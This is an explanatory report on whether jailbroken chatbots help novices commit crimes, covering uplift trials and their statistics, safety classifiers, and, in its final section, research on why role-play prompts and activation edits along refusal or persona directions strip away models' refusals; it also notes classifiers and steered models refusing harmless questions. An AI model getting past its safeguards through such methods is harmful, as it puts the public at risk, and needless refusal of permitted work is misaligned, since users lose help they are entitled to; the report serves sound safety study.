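# Jailbroken chatbots and criminal misuse by unskilled people: what the uplift studies show

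## What is the worry about chatbots and criminal instructions?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, including chemistry, microbiology and computer security. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with crimes, but some users find ways around that training. The worry is that someone who wants to do serious harm but doesn't know how could learn from a chatbot. In 2025, Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, said that the company's newest model had done better than earlier ones in internal tests at advising novices on producing biological weapons, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

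Only evidence can show whether chatbots make unskilled people more dangerous, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from very large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarising. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the model learns the patterns of language and many facts. In post-training, the developer adjusts how the model behaves. For instance, people rate its answers, and further training rewards the kinds of answer they rate highly.

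Models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, which does not erase what they learned earlier. Developers who want to remove the knowledge itself have to filter it out of the training data or try to suppress it afterwards, and Bengio and colleagues report that suppression has so far been hard to do robustly. A model that refuses may therefore still contain the answer, which gives people a reason to try to get round the refusal.

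Refusal also depends on judgement rather than a simple list of forbidden subjects. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks its Claude models to weigh how likely and how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and how much difference an answer makes if the information is freely available. The company points out that Claude usually cannot check who is asking. A question about maximum drug doses may come from a doctor or from someone pretending to be one. Such judgement can lead a model to refuse a legitimate request or help with a harmful one.

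A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks have the model speak as a fictional character. Developers train models to resist the jailbreaks they know about, and attackers then look for new ones. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse, and cite one crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

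Partly for this reason, developers add a second layer, a safety classifier, which is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes the classifier in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. When it flags a request, an older and less capable model answers instead. At launch the classifier diverted almost every question about biology, including harmless ones. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained it and cut these diversions by about 85%, but it still diverts questions about virology and toxicology. A classifier strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner also stops many students, so the company has to decide how many blocked students to accept.

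Neither layer of safeguards constrains someone using an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads the files can run the model on a private computer, where no company screens the traffic, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but only one skilled person has to do it and share the altered copy. In early 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. Safeguards on a closed model therefore delay misuse of a given capability, but probably do little more.

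### Uplift and the search baseline

Suppose two beginners each have to repair a petrol engine that will not start, one using a chatbot and the other using ordinary web search, with its forums, videos and scanned manuals. If the first beginner succeeds, we learn very little about the chatbot from that alone, because the second may succeed too.

Uplift is how much better, faster or more often people complete a task with a chatbot than without one. The search baseline is what the same people could achieve with ordinary web search and no chatbot. Suppose 50 of 100 beginners complete a repair with a chatbot, and 40 of 100 similar beginners complete it with search alone. The chatbot then accounts for about ten extra repairs, and crediting it with all 50 would overstate its effect fivefold. If the chatbot didn't change the number of repairs but cut the time from a week to an afternoon, that would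 count as uplift in speed. It could also confidently misidentify the faulty part, and the people who trusted it would do worse than with search alone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" presumes improvement, whereas a treatment effect, the usual term in medicine and economics, can be positive, zero or negative. It also finds that institutions use the word differently. The research organisation RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Published uplift figures may therefore not be comparable.

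The choice of baseline matters just as much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines its threshold for biological and chemical risk relative to the "tools available in 2021", as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy. Chatbots were not yet widely used then. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so a researcher who wants the same comparison today has to recreate the earlier conditions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had their search-only participants turn those summaries off.

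Policymakers often use another comparison, marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. A new model could offer large uplift over the web of 2021 and almost none over the open-weight models that anyone can already download. Marginal risk suits a company deciding whether to release one more model, although Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. The search baseline is better for judging whether chatbots as a class make crime easier.

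### Four questions that public debate runs together

News that a chatbot gave out dangerous instructions usually establishes one claim, but readers tend to infer three more. Each of the four needs its own kind of evidence.

- Will the model answer? Testers find out by asking. In red-teaming, they attack a model deliberately to find its weaknesses; in a covert test, investigators pose as ordinary users. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes getting past the safeguards of four leading chatbots, and adds that the information "wasn't new".
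- Is the answer correct? Models sometimes present false information as fact, an error that researchers call hallucination. The evidence here comes from expert review and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. On one benchmark that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a benchmark poses its questions well, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong reply.
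- Can an unskilled person carry it out? Somebody has to watch unskilled people try. Researchers do this in laboratories with harmless stand-in tasks, and the records of real offenders offer a second, much patchier source.
- Could that person have managed without the model? Only a comparison can tell, and the cleanest is an uplift trial, an experiment comparing people who have a chatbot with people who do not, on the same tasks.

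Single studies rarely cover all four parts of the worry: that chatbots will answer, that their answers are right, that they help more than web search, and that a novice can carry out the instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with chatbots and some with web search only, and scored the answers for accuracy. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate, and almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This is good evidence for the first three parts, but the study did not test whether participants could do the work in a laboratory. In a trial that did put 153 novices in a laboratory, chatbots produced no significant uplift on the main outcome and a modest benefit on intermediate steps, according to the survey of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for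 CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The two results are compatible, because someone who can answer a question correctly on a computer may still be unable to complete the procedure.

### Low-skill actors and tacit knowledge

A low-skill actor, or novice, is a person without training or experience in the field the crime requires. Novices may be highly educated in another field, and definitions differ on how much education they allow. Zhang and colleagues counted anyone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of their participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic refers to people with basic backgrounds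 in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A finding about engineering graduates may not apply to someone who left school at sixteen.

The worry centers on novices mostly because they vastly outnumber experts. An experienced microbiologist already knows most of what a chatbot could explain. If a tiny share of the population wants to commit mass murder, nearly all of those people are untrained, and lack of skill is a large part of what now stops them. If that obstacle shrank, more people could make a serious attempt even if nobody's intentions changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of people with access to enough rare knowledge to attempt such misuse is already growing.

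That conclusion is about knowledge, which is only one of the obstacles. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that a novice would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and execute complex procedures. Executing procedures involves tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. For example, a repair manual can state how tightly to fasten a bolt, but people learn to sense when a rusted bolt is about to snap by breaking a few. Laboratory work depends on many small judgements like that, and if they are what mainly stops novices, even perfect written instructions should help them little.

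One of the main questions in this debate is how much tacit knowledge chatbots can supply. Bengio and colleagues think they can supply some kinds, partly because newer systems can watch a video feed or listen to a description and advise the user in real time. The virology benchmark also suggests this, since it tests troubleshooting that people normally learn by working in a lab. But a novice who knows the likely cause of a failure may still lack the manual skill to fix it. Trials in which novices carry out real procedures are needed to find out how much that knowledge makes up for the missing skill.

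### Crimes for which evidence exists

Researchers have studied biological attack most closely, but only indirectly. National security laws and the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons restrict what anyone may test or publish, so the trials use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Developers' own assessments have also changed quickly. In 2025 Anthropic said it was "not yet empirically established" that AI could help individuals obtain and use such weapons, and added protections to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution. By August 2026, The Next Web reported, the company had found in tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", with capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The second phrase compares the model with what a person could find without it, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the model will answer. It also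 means that null results from older models deserve less weight than they once did.

Covert tests such as GAO's show what chatbots will provide about explosives and armed attack. The tests cannot measure uplift because they do not compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only a search engine.

Hacking differs from both because the whole crime can take place on a computer, so the software can carry out some of the steps instead of just explaining them. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to a summary of the safety report's findings carried by AAP, the Australian news agency. Much of the evidence comes from incident reports by AI developers and security firms. Bengio and colleagues read these as showing that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and they caution that a rise in recorded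 attacks may partly reflect better detection.

Fraud requires the least skill. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the same report's finding that many tools for making fake images, voices and text are cheap or free and "require no technical expertise". There are many cases, but little systematic data on how common they are. Many swindles never required much training, so uplift in fraud may consist less of novices gaining the skill to commit it than of the same people reaching more victims, with more convincing material, in less time.

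## How is uplift measured against ordinary search?

A beginner can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers measure uplift by comparing groups of similar people, one of which has only ordinary web search. The uplift they find depends partly on how good the chatbot is and partly on how much people could already do with web search, and some evidence on web search is much older than chatbots.

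### What the internet already offered

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts that within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online. Congress told the Attorney General to find out how easily the public could get such instructions and how far criminals had used them. The US Department of Justice (1997) had little trouble answering the first question. Its staff found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject in the Library of Congress, and more than 110 texts through a single website. They concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them from reference books, underground publishers and the internet.

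The second part was harder, because finding instructions in a suspect's possession doesn't show that the suspect followed them or couldn't have used a library book instead. Between 1985 and mid-1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had taken from the internet. Bombings in the United States had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted that it had no data on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. It still expected published instructions to play a significant role in future attacks. In 1999 Congress made it a crime to share such instructions with the intent that someone use them in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient plans to do so.

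By the late 1990s, a lack of written instructions was probably not what stopped most would-be bombers. A chatbot that repeats a recipe already on the web adds little to what a user could find by searching, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Michael Kenney argued in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that manuals might help terrorists less than the authorities feared, because the internet spreads abstract technical knowledge well but practical know-how badly. He called the first kind *techne*, which an author can set down in explicit steps. He called the second *mētis*, which people develop by doing a thing repeatedly in a particular place. Mētis is close to what other researchers call tacit knowledge.

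The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) supports the same argument with five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, including interviews with militants and police. Doctors were behind the failed 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow, while petty criminals carried out the far deadlier London bombings of 2005. Education evidently did not make up for a lack of skill. Plotters also cannot practise until they are competent, because practice exposes them to neighbours and police.

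Researchers cannot determine from interviews and case histories how many attacks better instructions would have changed. Kenney was also writing about manuals and a web with much less instructional video than today's. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer questions, so it may teach some of what Kenney thought only practice could, and researchers can test that in a trial. The other part of mētis, which includes getting materials and practising unnoticed, is much harder to test.

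### How researchers run an uplift trial

The worked example below uses figures from the research group Active Site's 153-person laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's design in enough detail to show each step's purpose.

Researchers begin by deciding who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most participants were undergraduates. Because researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, every design assumes that certain traits of real offenders matter more than others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, collects advice from people who have run such trials. Some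 warned that a company's own staff or people with security clearances, though convenient to use, may know more than the offenders they stand in for.

The next step is to assign participants to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the technically confident might mostly pick the chatbot, and their success would be wrongly credited to it. Random assignment spreads such traits roughly evenly across the groups, including traits that nobody thought to measure. In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, and the staff could not see the resulting list. Zhang and colleagues instead had ten of their participants alternate between chatbot and search from task to task. This allows each person's results with the two tools to be compared, but gives up some of the protection of random assignment.

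The groups, which researchers call arms, should differ only in access to the chatbot. Both arms of the Active Site trial could use search engines, online textbooks and video sites, and could read forums. The chatbot arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the control arm, which had no chatbots, the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries above search results. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask knowledgeable friends for help. Everyone had the same four hours of training in chatbot use before being randomly assigned to an arm. If only the chatbot arm had been trained, any biology participants learned from the training could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

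The task has to resemble part of the crime without being dangerous. Active Site used harmless materials in laboratory exercises that require similar skills. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a benign substitute may not simulate the real thing well, and that it is hard to tell how well it does. Designers also have to choose between following a whole sequence of steps and studying one step closely. If they let participants pick their own method, they need equipment for every method someone might pick. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and a stock of materials, so their study did not test whether a novice could obtain either.

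Participants know whether they have a chatbot, since no placebo for one exists. Studies can still keep the assessors from knowing which arm a result came from, which is called blinded scoring. At Active Site, two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two arms' samples together before the assessors saw them. Otherwise, an assessor who expects chatbots to help might score borderline samples from the chatbot arm more generously.

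Finally, researchers preregister the trial by publicly recording, in advance, the main outcome and how they will analyse it. Otherwise, a team with several tasks, definitions of success and subgroups could try combinations until one looked impressive. Active Site registered its trial before participants started work, and its detailed analysis plan later, before the analysts learned who had been in which arm. It also lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, again before the analysts knew. People who do not know who was in which arm cannot deliberately choose a change that favours one, but readers should still be told about such changes.

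Twenty-five of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and counted them as not having finished. Removing them would have brought back the problem that random assignment solved, because people who give up on a chatbot may differ from people who give up on a search engine.

### From successes to a measure of uplift

In the earlier example of engine repairs, 50 of 100 beginners succeeded with a chatbot and 40 of 100 with search alone. The risk difference is the first success rate minus the second, here 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, here 50/40, or 1.25. Statisticians use "risk" for the chance of any outcome, good or bad. A risk ratio of 1 means the arms did equally well, and a ratio below 1 means the chatbot arm did worse.

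The risk ratio and the risk difference can leave very different impressions of the same result. If chatbots raised a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, the risk ratio would be 4 and the risk difference only 0.03 percentage points. A ratio can also compare something other than success rates. The fourfold figure from Zhang and colleagues is a ratio of accuracy scores, so it does not mean that four times as many people succeeded.

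Both measures come from one group of volunteers, and a different group would have produced somewhat different numbers. Researchers express that uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. If the interval for a risk ratio includes 1, or the interval for a risk difference includes 0, the data are compatible with no effect, and researchers say the result is not statistically significant. In the repair example, the risk difference is ten extra repairs per hundred people, but its interval runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

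Active Site's main outcome was whether participants completed three linked laboratory tasks. Four of 77 people in the chatbot arm did, compared with 5 of 76 in the search arm.

- Success rate with chatbots: 4/77 = 5.2%
- Success rate with search only: 5/76 = 6.6%
- Risk difference: 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points
- Risk ratio: 5.2/6.6 = 0.79

This result doesn't establish whether chatbots helped or hindered novices. The point estimate is that chatbots made them about a fifth less likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people in the chatbot arm had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.18, in favor of chatbots.

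How many people would a trial need in order to notice a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%? Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. The usual test is two-sided at the 5% level, so it looks for a change in either direction and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. A standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is:

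n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0658 and p₂ = 0.1316, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1758 / 0.00433, or about 320 people per arm. Active Site had about a quarter of that number per arm. The number needed depends strongly on how often people succeed with search alone and on how large an effect one wants to detect.

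| Success with search only | Success with chatbot | Risk ratio | People needed in each arm (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 2,300 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2.0 | 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.7% | 3.0 | 100 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 70 |
| 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 385 |

Hong and colleagues planned for the rates in the fourth row. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and so needs fewer participants, and calculated that about 75 in each arm would give them 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. At the success rate they saw in the search arm, they put their power to detect a doubling of the odds at about 36%, which means the trial would miss a real effect of that size almost two times out of three. At rates this low, doubling the odds is nearly the same as doubling the success rate.

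A null result in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have no effect. It is much stronger evidence against a very large effect, because a tenfold increase would have meant about 50 successes in the chatbot arm, an obvious difference.

Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an Anthropic trial with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another team's pilot with five people in each arm. The pilot showed a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it. Even if nobody in the search arm had succeeded, four of the five chatbot users would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

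*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims about AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. At that threshold, the 320 people needed per arm would rise to about 540.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the goal as a scientific understanding of how uplift works and how different people interact with AI. It holds that no study size is objectively optimal, although larger studies are more likely to catch the interactions that matter. This is a good reason to run small studies and watch the participants closely, but not to treat their null results as reassuring.

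Much of the confusion comes from one-sentence summaries of trials. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for them that includes the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For the worked example, the summary would read roughly like this: among Boston-area novices, access to mid-2025 chatbots changed the completion rate over eight weeks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly −9 to +6), compared with web search alone. The trial does not support the much stronger claim that chatbots do not help novices.

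### What biases the result, and in which direction

Recruiting more people narrows the confidence interval, but it does nothing about a flaw in the design that pushes every measurement the same way.

The search baseline is getting harder to reproduce. Researchers can turn off the AI summaries above search results, but AI tools have written a growing share of ordinary web pages. Control participants who read those pages are getting some help from AI, which shrinks the measured uplift. They may also use a chatbot at home, which has the same effect. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's search arm reported occasional chatbot use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving participants monitored devices, partly because a bonus for success gives them a reason to cheat.

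AI in search counts as contamination in a study of chatbots as a class, but a company estimating the marginal risk of a new model should leave it in.

Trials can also err in the opposite direction, though this gets less attention, by barring participants from posting questions on forums or messaging a friend. A determined person might look for such human help, and a chatbot substitutes for it, so excluding it from both arms probably makes the chatbot look somewhat more useful than it would be outside the trial.

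Safeguards can bias the result either way, depending on which offender the researchers have in mind. If they are left on, participants may get refusals or deliberately vague answers, and the trial will understate what the model can do for someone who knows how to bypass the safeguards. Removing them brings the trial closer to measuring the most the model could contribute, which overstates the help an ordinary user would get from the public product. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, which suits a study of capability. It also makes the lack of a significant effect a little more informative, since blocking by classifiers cannot explain it.

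The effect of using paid volunteers is harder to judge. They lack a criminal's motive, and a determined offender may persist through failures that would make a volunteer give up. That suggests trials understate how often a real offender would succeed. But persistence also helps people who use search engines, so it could raise both success rates and leave the ratio between them unchanged or even smaller. Volunteers also work in safety, with equipment provided and no need for secrecy, which would tend to make trials overstate success in both groups. McCaslin and colleagues recommend pay that fits the participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones, to bring their effort closer to that of a motivated offender, though pay can't reproduce the rest of an offender's situation.

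Participants' lack of practice with chatbots most likely leads trials to understate uplift. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that participants use chatbots less than researchers expect. Some participants did not know that they could upload a photograph of a failed experiment. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the chatbot arm never uploaded an image, though it is unclear whether more uploads would have helped. Some practitioners, however, reported that participants rely on the chatbot and forget that they can also search the web.

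The models tested are also out of date by the time the results are published. Active Site's participants worked from June to August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. Several generations of stronger models have come out since. If newer models are more useful to novices, a published trial understates current uplift, and the error grows over time. New releases also complicate a trial while it is running. Active Site gave its chatbot arm two new models partway through, which kept the test realistic but changed the treatment between week one and week eight. Keeping the original models throughout would have made the results easier to interpret, but they would have applied to older models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describes partial remedies, including shared libraries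 of standard tasks that would make trials of successive models easier to compare.

Most of these biases make measured uplift too small, but some make it too large, and those may matter more than they seem to. Nobody has measured how large any of the biases is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has published five lessons by a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial. One is that we do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, and that future studies should investigate this directly.

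### Trials, benchmarks and written plans

Because these trials are slow and hard to interpret, a company might prefer to test the model on a benchmark, without volunteers. A benchmark takes hours or days and costs little to repeat on each new model. When models did worse than experts on biology questions, a company could use the scores to help argue that its model was not dangerous. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show how much the model would help a novice.

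Trials can close that gap, but METR's first lesson is that they do not fit commercial schedules. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies would keep running for every model in between.

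This works only if a company can correct a mistake after release. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a later trial finds a problem, but for an open-weight model the evidence is needed before release.

Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing an additional model is cheap once the participants have been recruited. According to METR, people who can organise such a study well are scarce. Harder studies will need them even more. For example, to find out whether AI helps teams of experts design something new, researchers would have to recruit busy specialists and decide what counts as success on a problem that nobody has solved.

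Safety classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show an urgent need for them will have them late. METR recommends developing and testing safeguards early. This also gives the developer time to reduce the number of harmless questions the safeguards block.

Expert grading of written plans is a compromise between a benchmark and a laboratory trial. Participants with and without chatbots write out how they would carry out a task, and specialists score the plans. This needs no laboratory, lets participants choose any method, and can cover stages that no ethics board would let anyone carry out. But many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found such tasks highly dubious as a substitute for real attempts. Someone can write a correct plan and still fail to carry it out, which was Kenney's point about manuals.

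*Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length alone, without any gain in ability. Graders who recognise a chatbot's style are no longer blind to which study arm a plan came from. If a participant pastes in the chatbot's answer with little change, the score mostly measures the model's ability.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers expose the last problem by publishing three scores for the same task: people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. They would also publish uplift ratios and confidence intervals. If the AI alone scores about the same as people using it, the participants probably added little of their own. If the AI alone scores higher, as Zhang and colleagues often found, the participants are not getting as much help from the model as it could give. In that case, uplift could grow as people get better at using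 chatbots, even if the models stop improving.

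## Why does role-play weaken a model's refusals?

A persona prompt tells a model to speak as a given character. Many of these prompts don't hide the harmful request, yet a model that refuses the plain request will often answer it in character, so disguise can't be the whole explanation. According to *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026), persona prompts change the role the model plays but not the intent of the request, while most defences target the wording of instructions.

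### The 2023 explanation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two features of training, one of which it calls competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a persona prompt can make them conflict, because refusing would mean disobeying the instruction to stay in character. Once a reply has begun in character, the model's training on ordinary text also makes it more likely to continue than to break off and refuse.

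The other feature is mismatched generalisation, meaning that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. The paper's clearest examples involve unusual text formats, but the same gap plausibly exists for characters. A model learns to imitate an enormous range of people from its pre-training text, but its developers can show it examples of refusing in only some of those roles.

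Developers can partly fix this weakness by training models directly on role-play. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had done this with Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play attempt in their tests, including some that worked on OpenAI's GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request when it came with the same role-play prompts, so it may have learned to refuse based more on the role-play format than on whether the request was harmful. Other kinds of jailbreak still worked on it, and for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test, at least one method got an answer.

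Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because the conflict comes from what developers train them to do. Their results were mixed. Role-play was much less effective on GPT-4 than on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4 could follow complicated inputs that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and some of those inputs got past its refusals.

They had to infer this from the models' responses, because GPT-4 and Claude are closed. Later researchers used open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can record and edit.

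### Refusal as a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Each layer of the model updates this list, and most of the models discussed here have roughly 30 to 80 layers. We can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in which certain numbers rise and others fall together.

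To find the direction associated with refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared average activations on two sets of requests:

refusal direction = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

A difference in averages could accompany refusal without causing it, so the researchers also edited the activations. When they removed the activity along this direction, refusals of harmful requests dropped sharply. When they added activity along it, models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

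"The refusal direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability. But steering a model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so a single direction seems a reasonable approximation for most practical purposes.

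Models also represent whether a request is harmful, and this is partly separate from whether they will refuse it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B (8B means about eight billion parameters). In some late layers, the directions for harm and refusal are nearly at right angles, so activity can be high along one and low along the other. With persona prompts, the harm signal stayed strong, but the refusal signal was weak before the model had written a word. Both signals came back strongly as the model wrote the harmful answer, but too late to stop it.

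Other jailbreaks in the same study weakened the harm signal itself, so this account doesn't cover every way of getting past a refusal.

### What changes when a model plays a character

Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic and phrasing too, so it is hard to tell what a difference in a model's internal activations means. To address this, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They gave both versions to four open models, plainly and inside four role-play prompts. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, depending on the model and test set, but only between 0% and 10.4% when the requests were inside role-play prompts.

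They then measured how well the activations still separated harmful from harmless requests, both at the request itself and at the tokens just before the answer begins. If d₁ is the average harmful-minus-harmless difference for plain requests and d₂ is the same difference under role-play, the score is:

score = (d₂ · d₁) / (d₁ · d₁)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A score of 1 means the separation along its original direction is as strong as it was without role-play, and a score of 0 means none of it is left along that direction.

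When role-play stopped a model from refusing a request, the signal in the late layers of three of the models that the request was harmful kept 0.75 to 0.80 of its original strength at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between these two points a safety relay. When a model kept refusing despite the role-play, the signal at the start of the answer was stronger, at 0.26 to 0.30. That is still less than a third of its original strength, so the signal there tracks refusal but doesn't fully explain it.

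The plain requests came with a standard system message (a short background instruction to the model) and the role-play versions did not, which could explain some of the change in the Llama and Qwen models. But Google's Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Chowdhury and colleagues next added back the difference in activity that role-play had removed, without changing the prompt. With selected settings, the models refused every harmful request for which role-play had reversed the refusal. This is good evidence that activity at the start of the answer helps to cause refusal, but the researchers designed and tested the edit on the same requests. They tested later edits on new requests, and some had serious side effects. One that countered the effect of the fictional scenario was a poor repair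 because it also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

These measurements don't isolate the effect of the character itself. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) looked for a direction associated with a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under opposite instructions. The direction they found was closer to perpendicular to the refusal direction than opposite to it, so the persona isn't simply the reverse of refusal. Adding activity along the persona direction cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

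Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts late, blocking a refusal the model has already computed. Strengthening refusal in an early layer of Llama did not bring refusals back, while strengthening it in two late layers brought them back to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction did not restore them.

The 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li had added the persona activity at layer 20, so removing it at the same layer mostly undoes their own edit. Removing it at layer 22, after the model had processed it further, is a better test, and that still restored refusals to 85.9%. The conclusion that the persona acts after refusal also follows partly from the choice of layer 20, since the early boost to refusal came at layer 14. Because Zhong and Li injected the persona directly instead of using a role-play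 prompt, the experiment shows that persona activity can block refusal, but not that ordinary role-play does so in the same way or at the same depth.

### Attempts at repair

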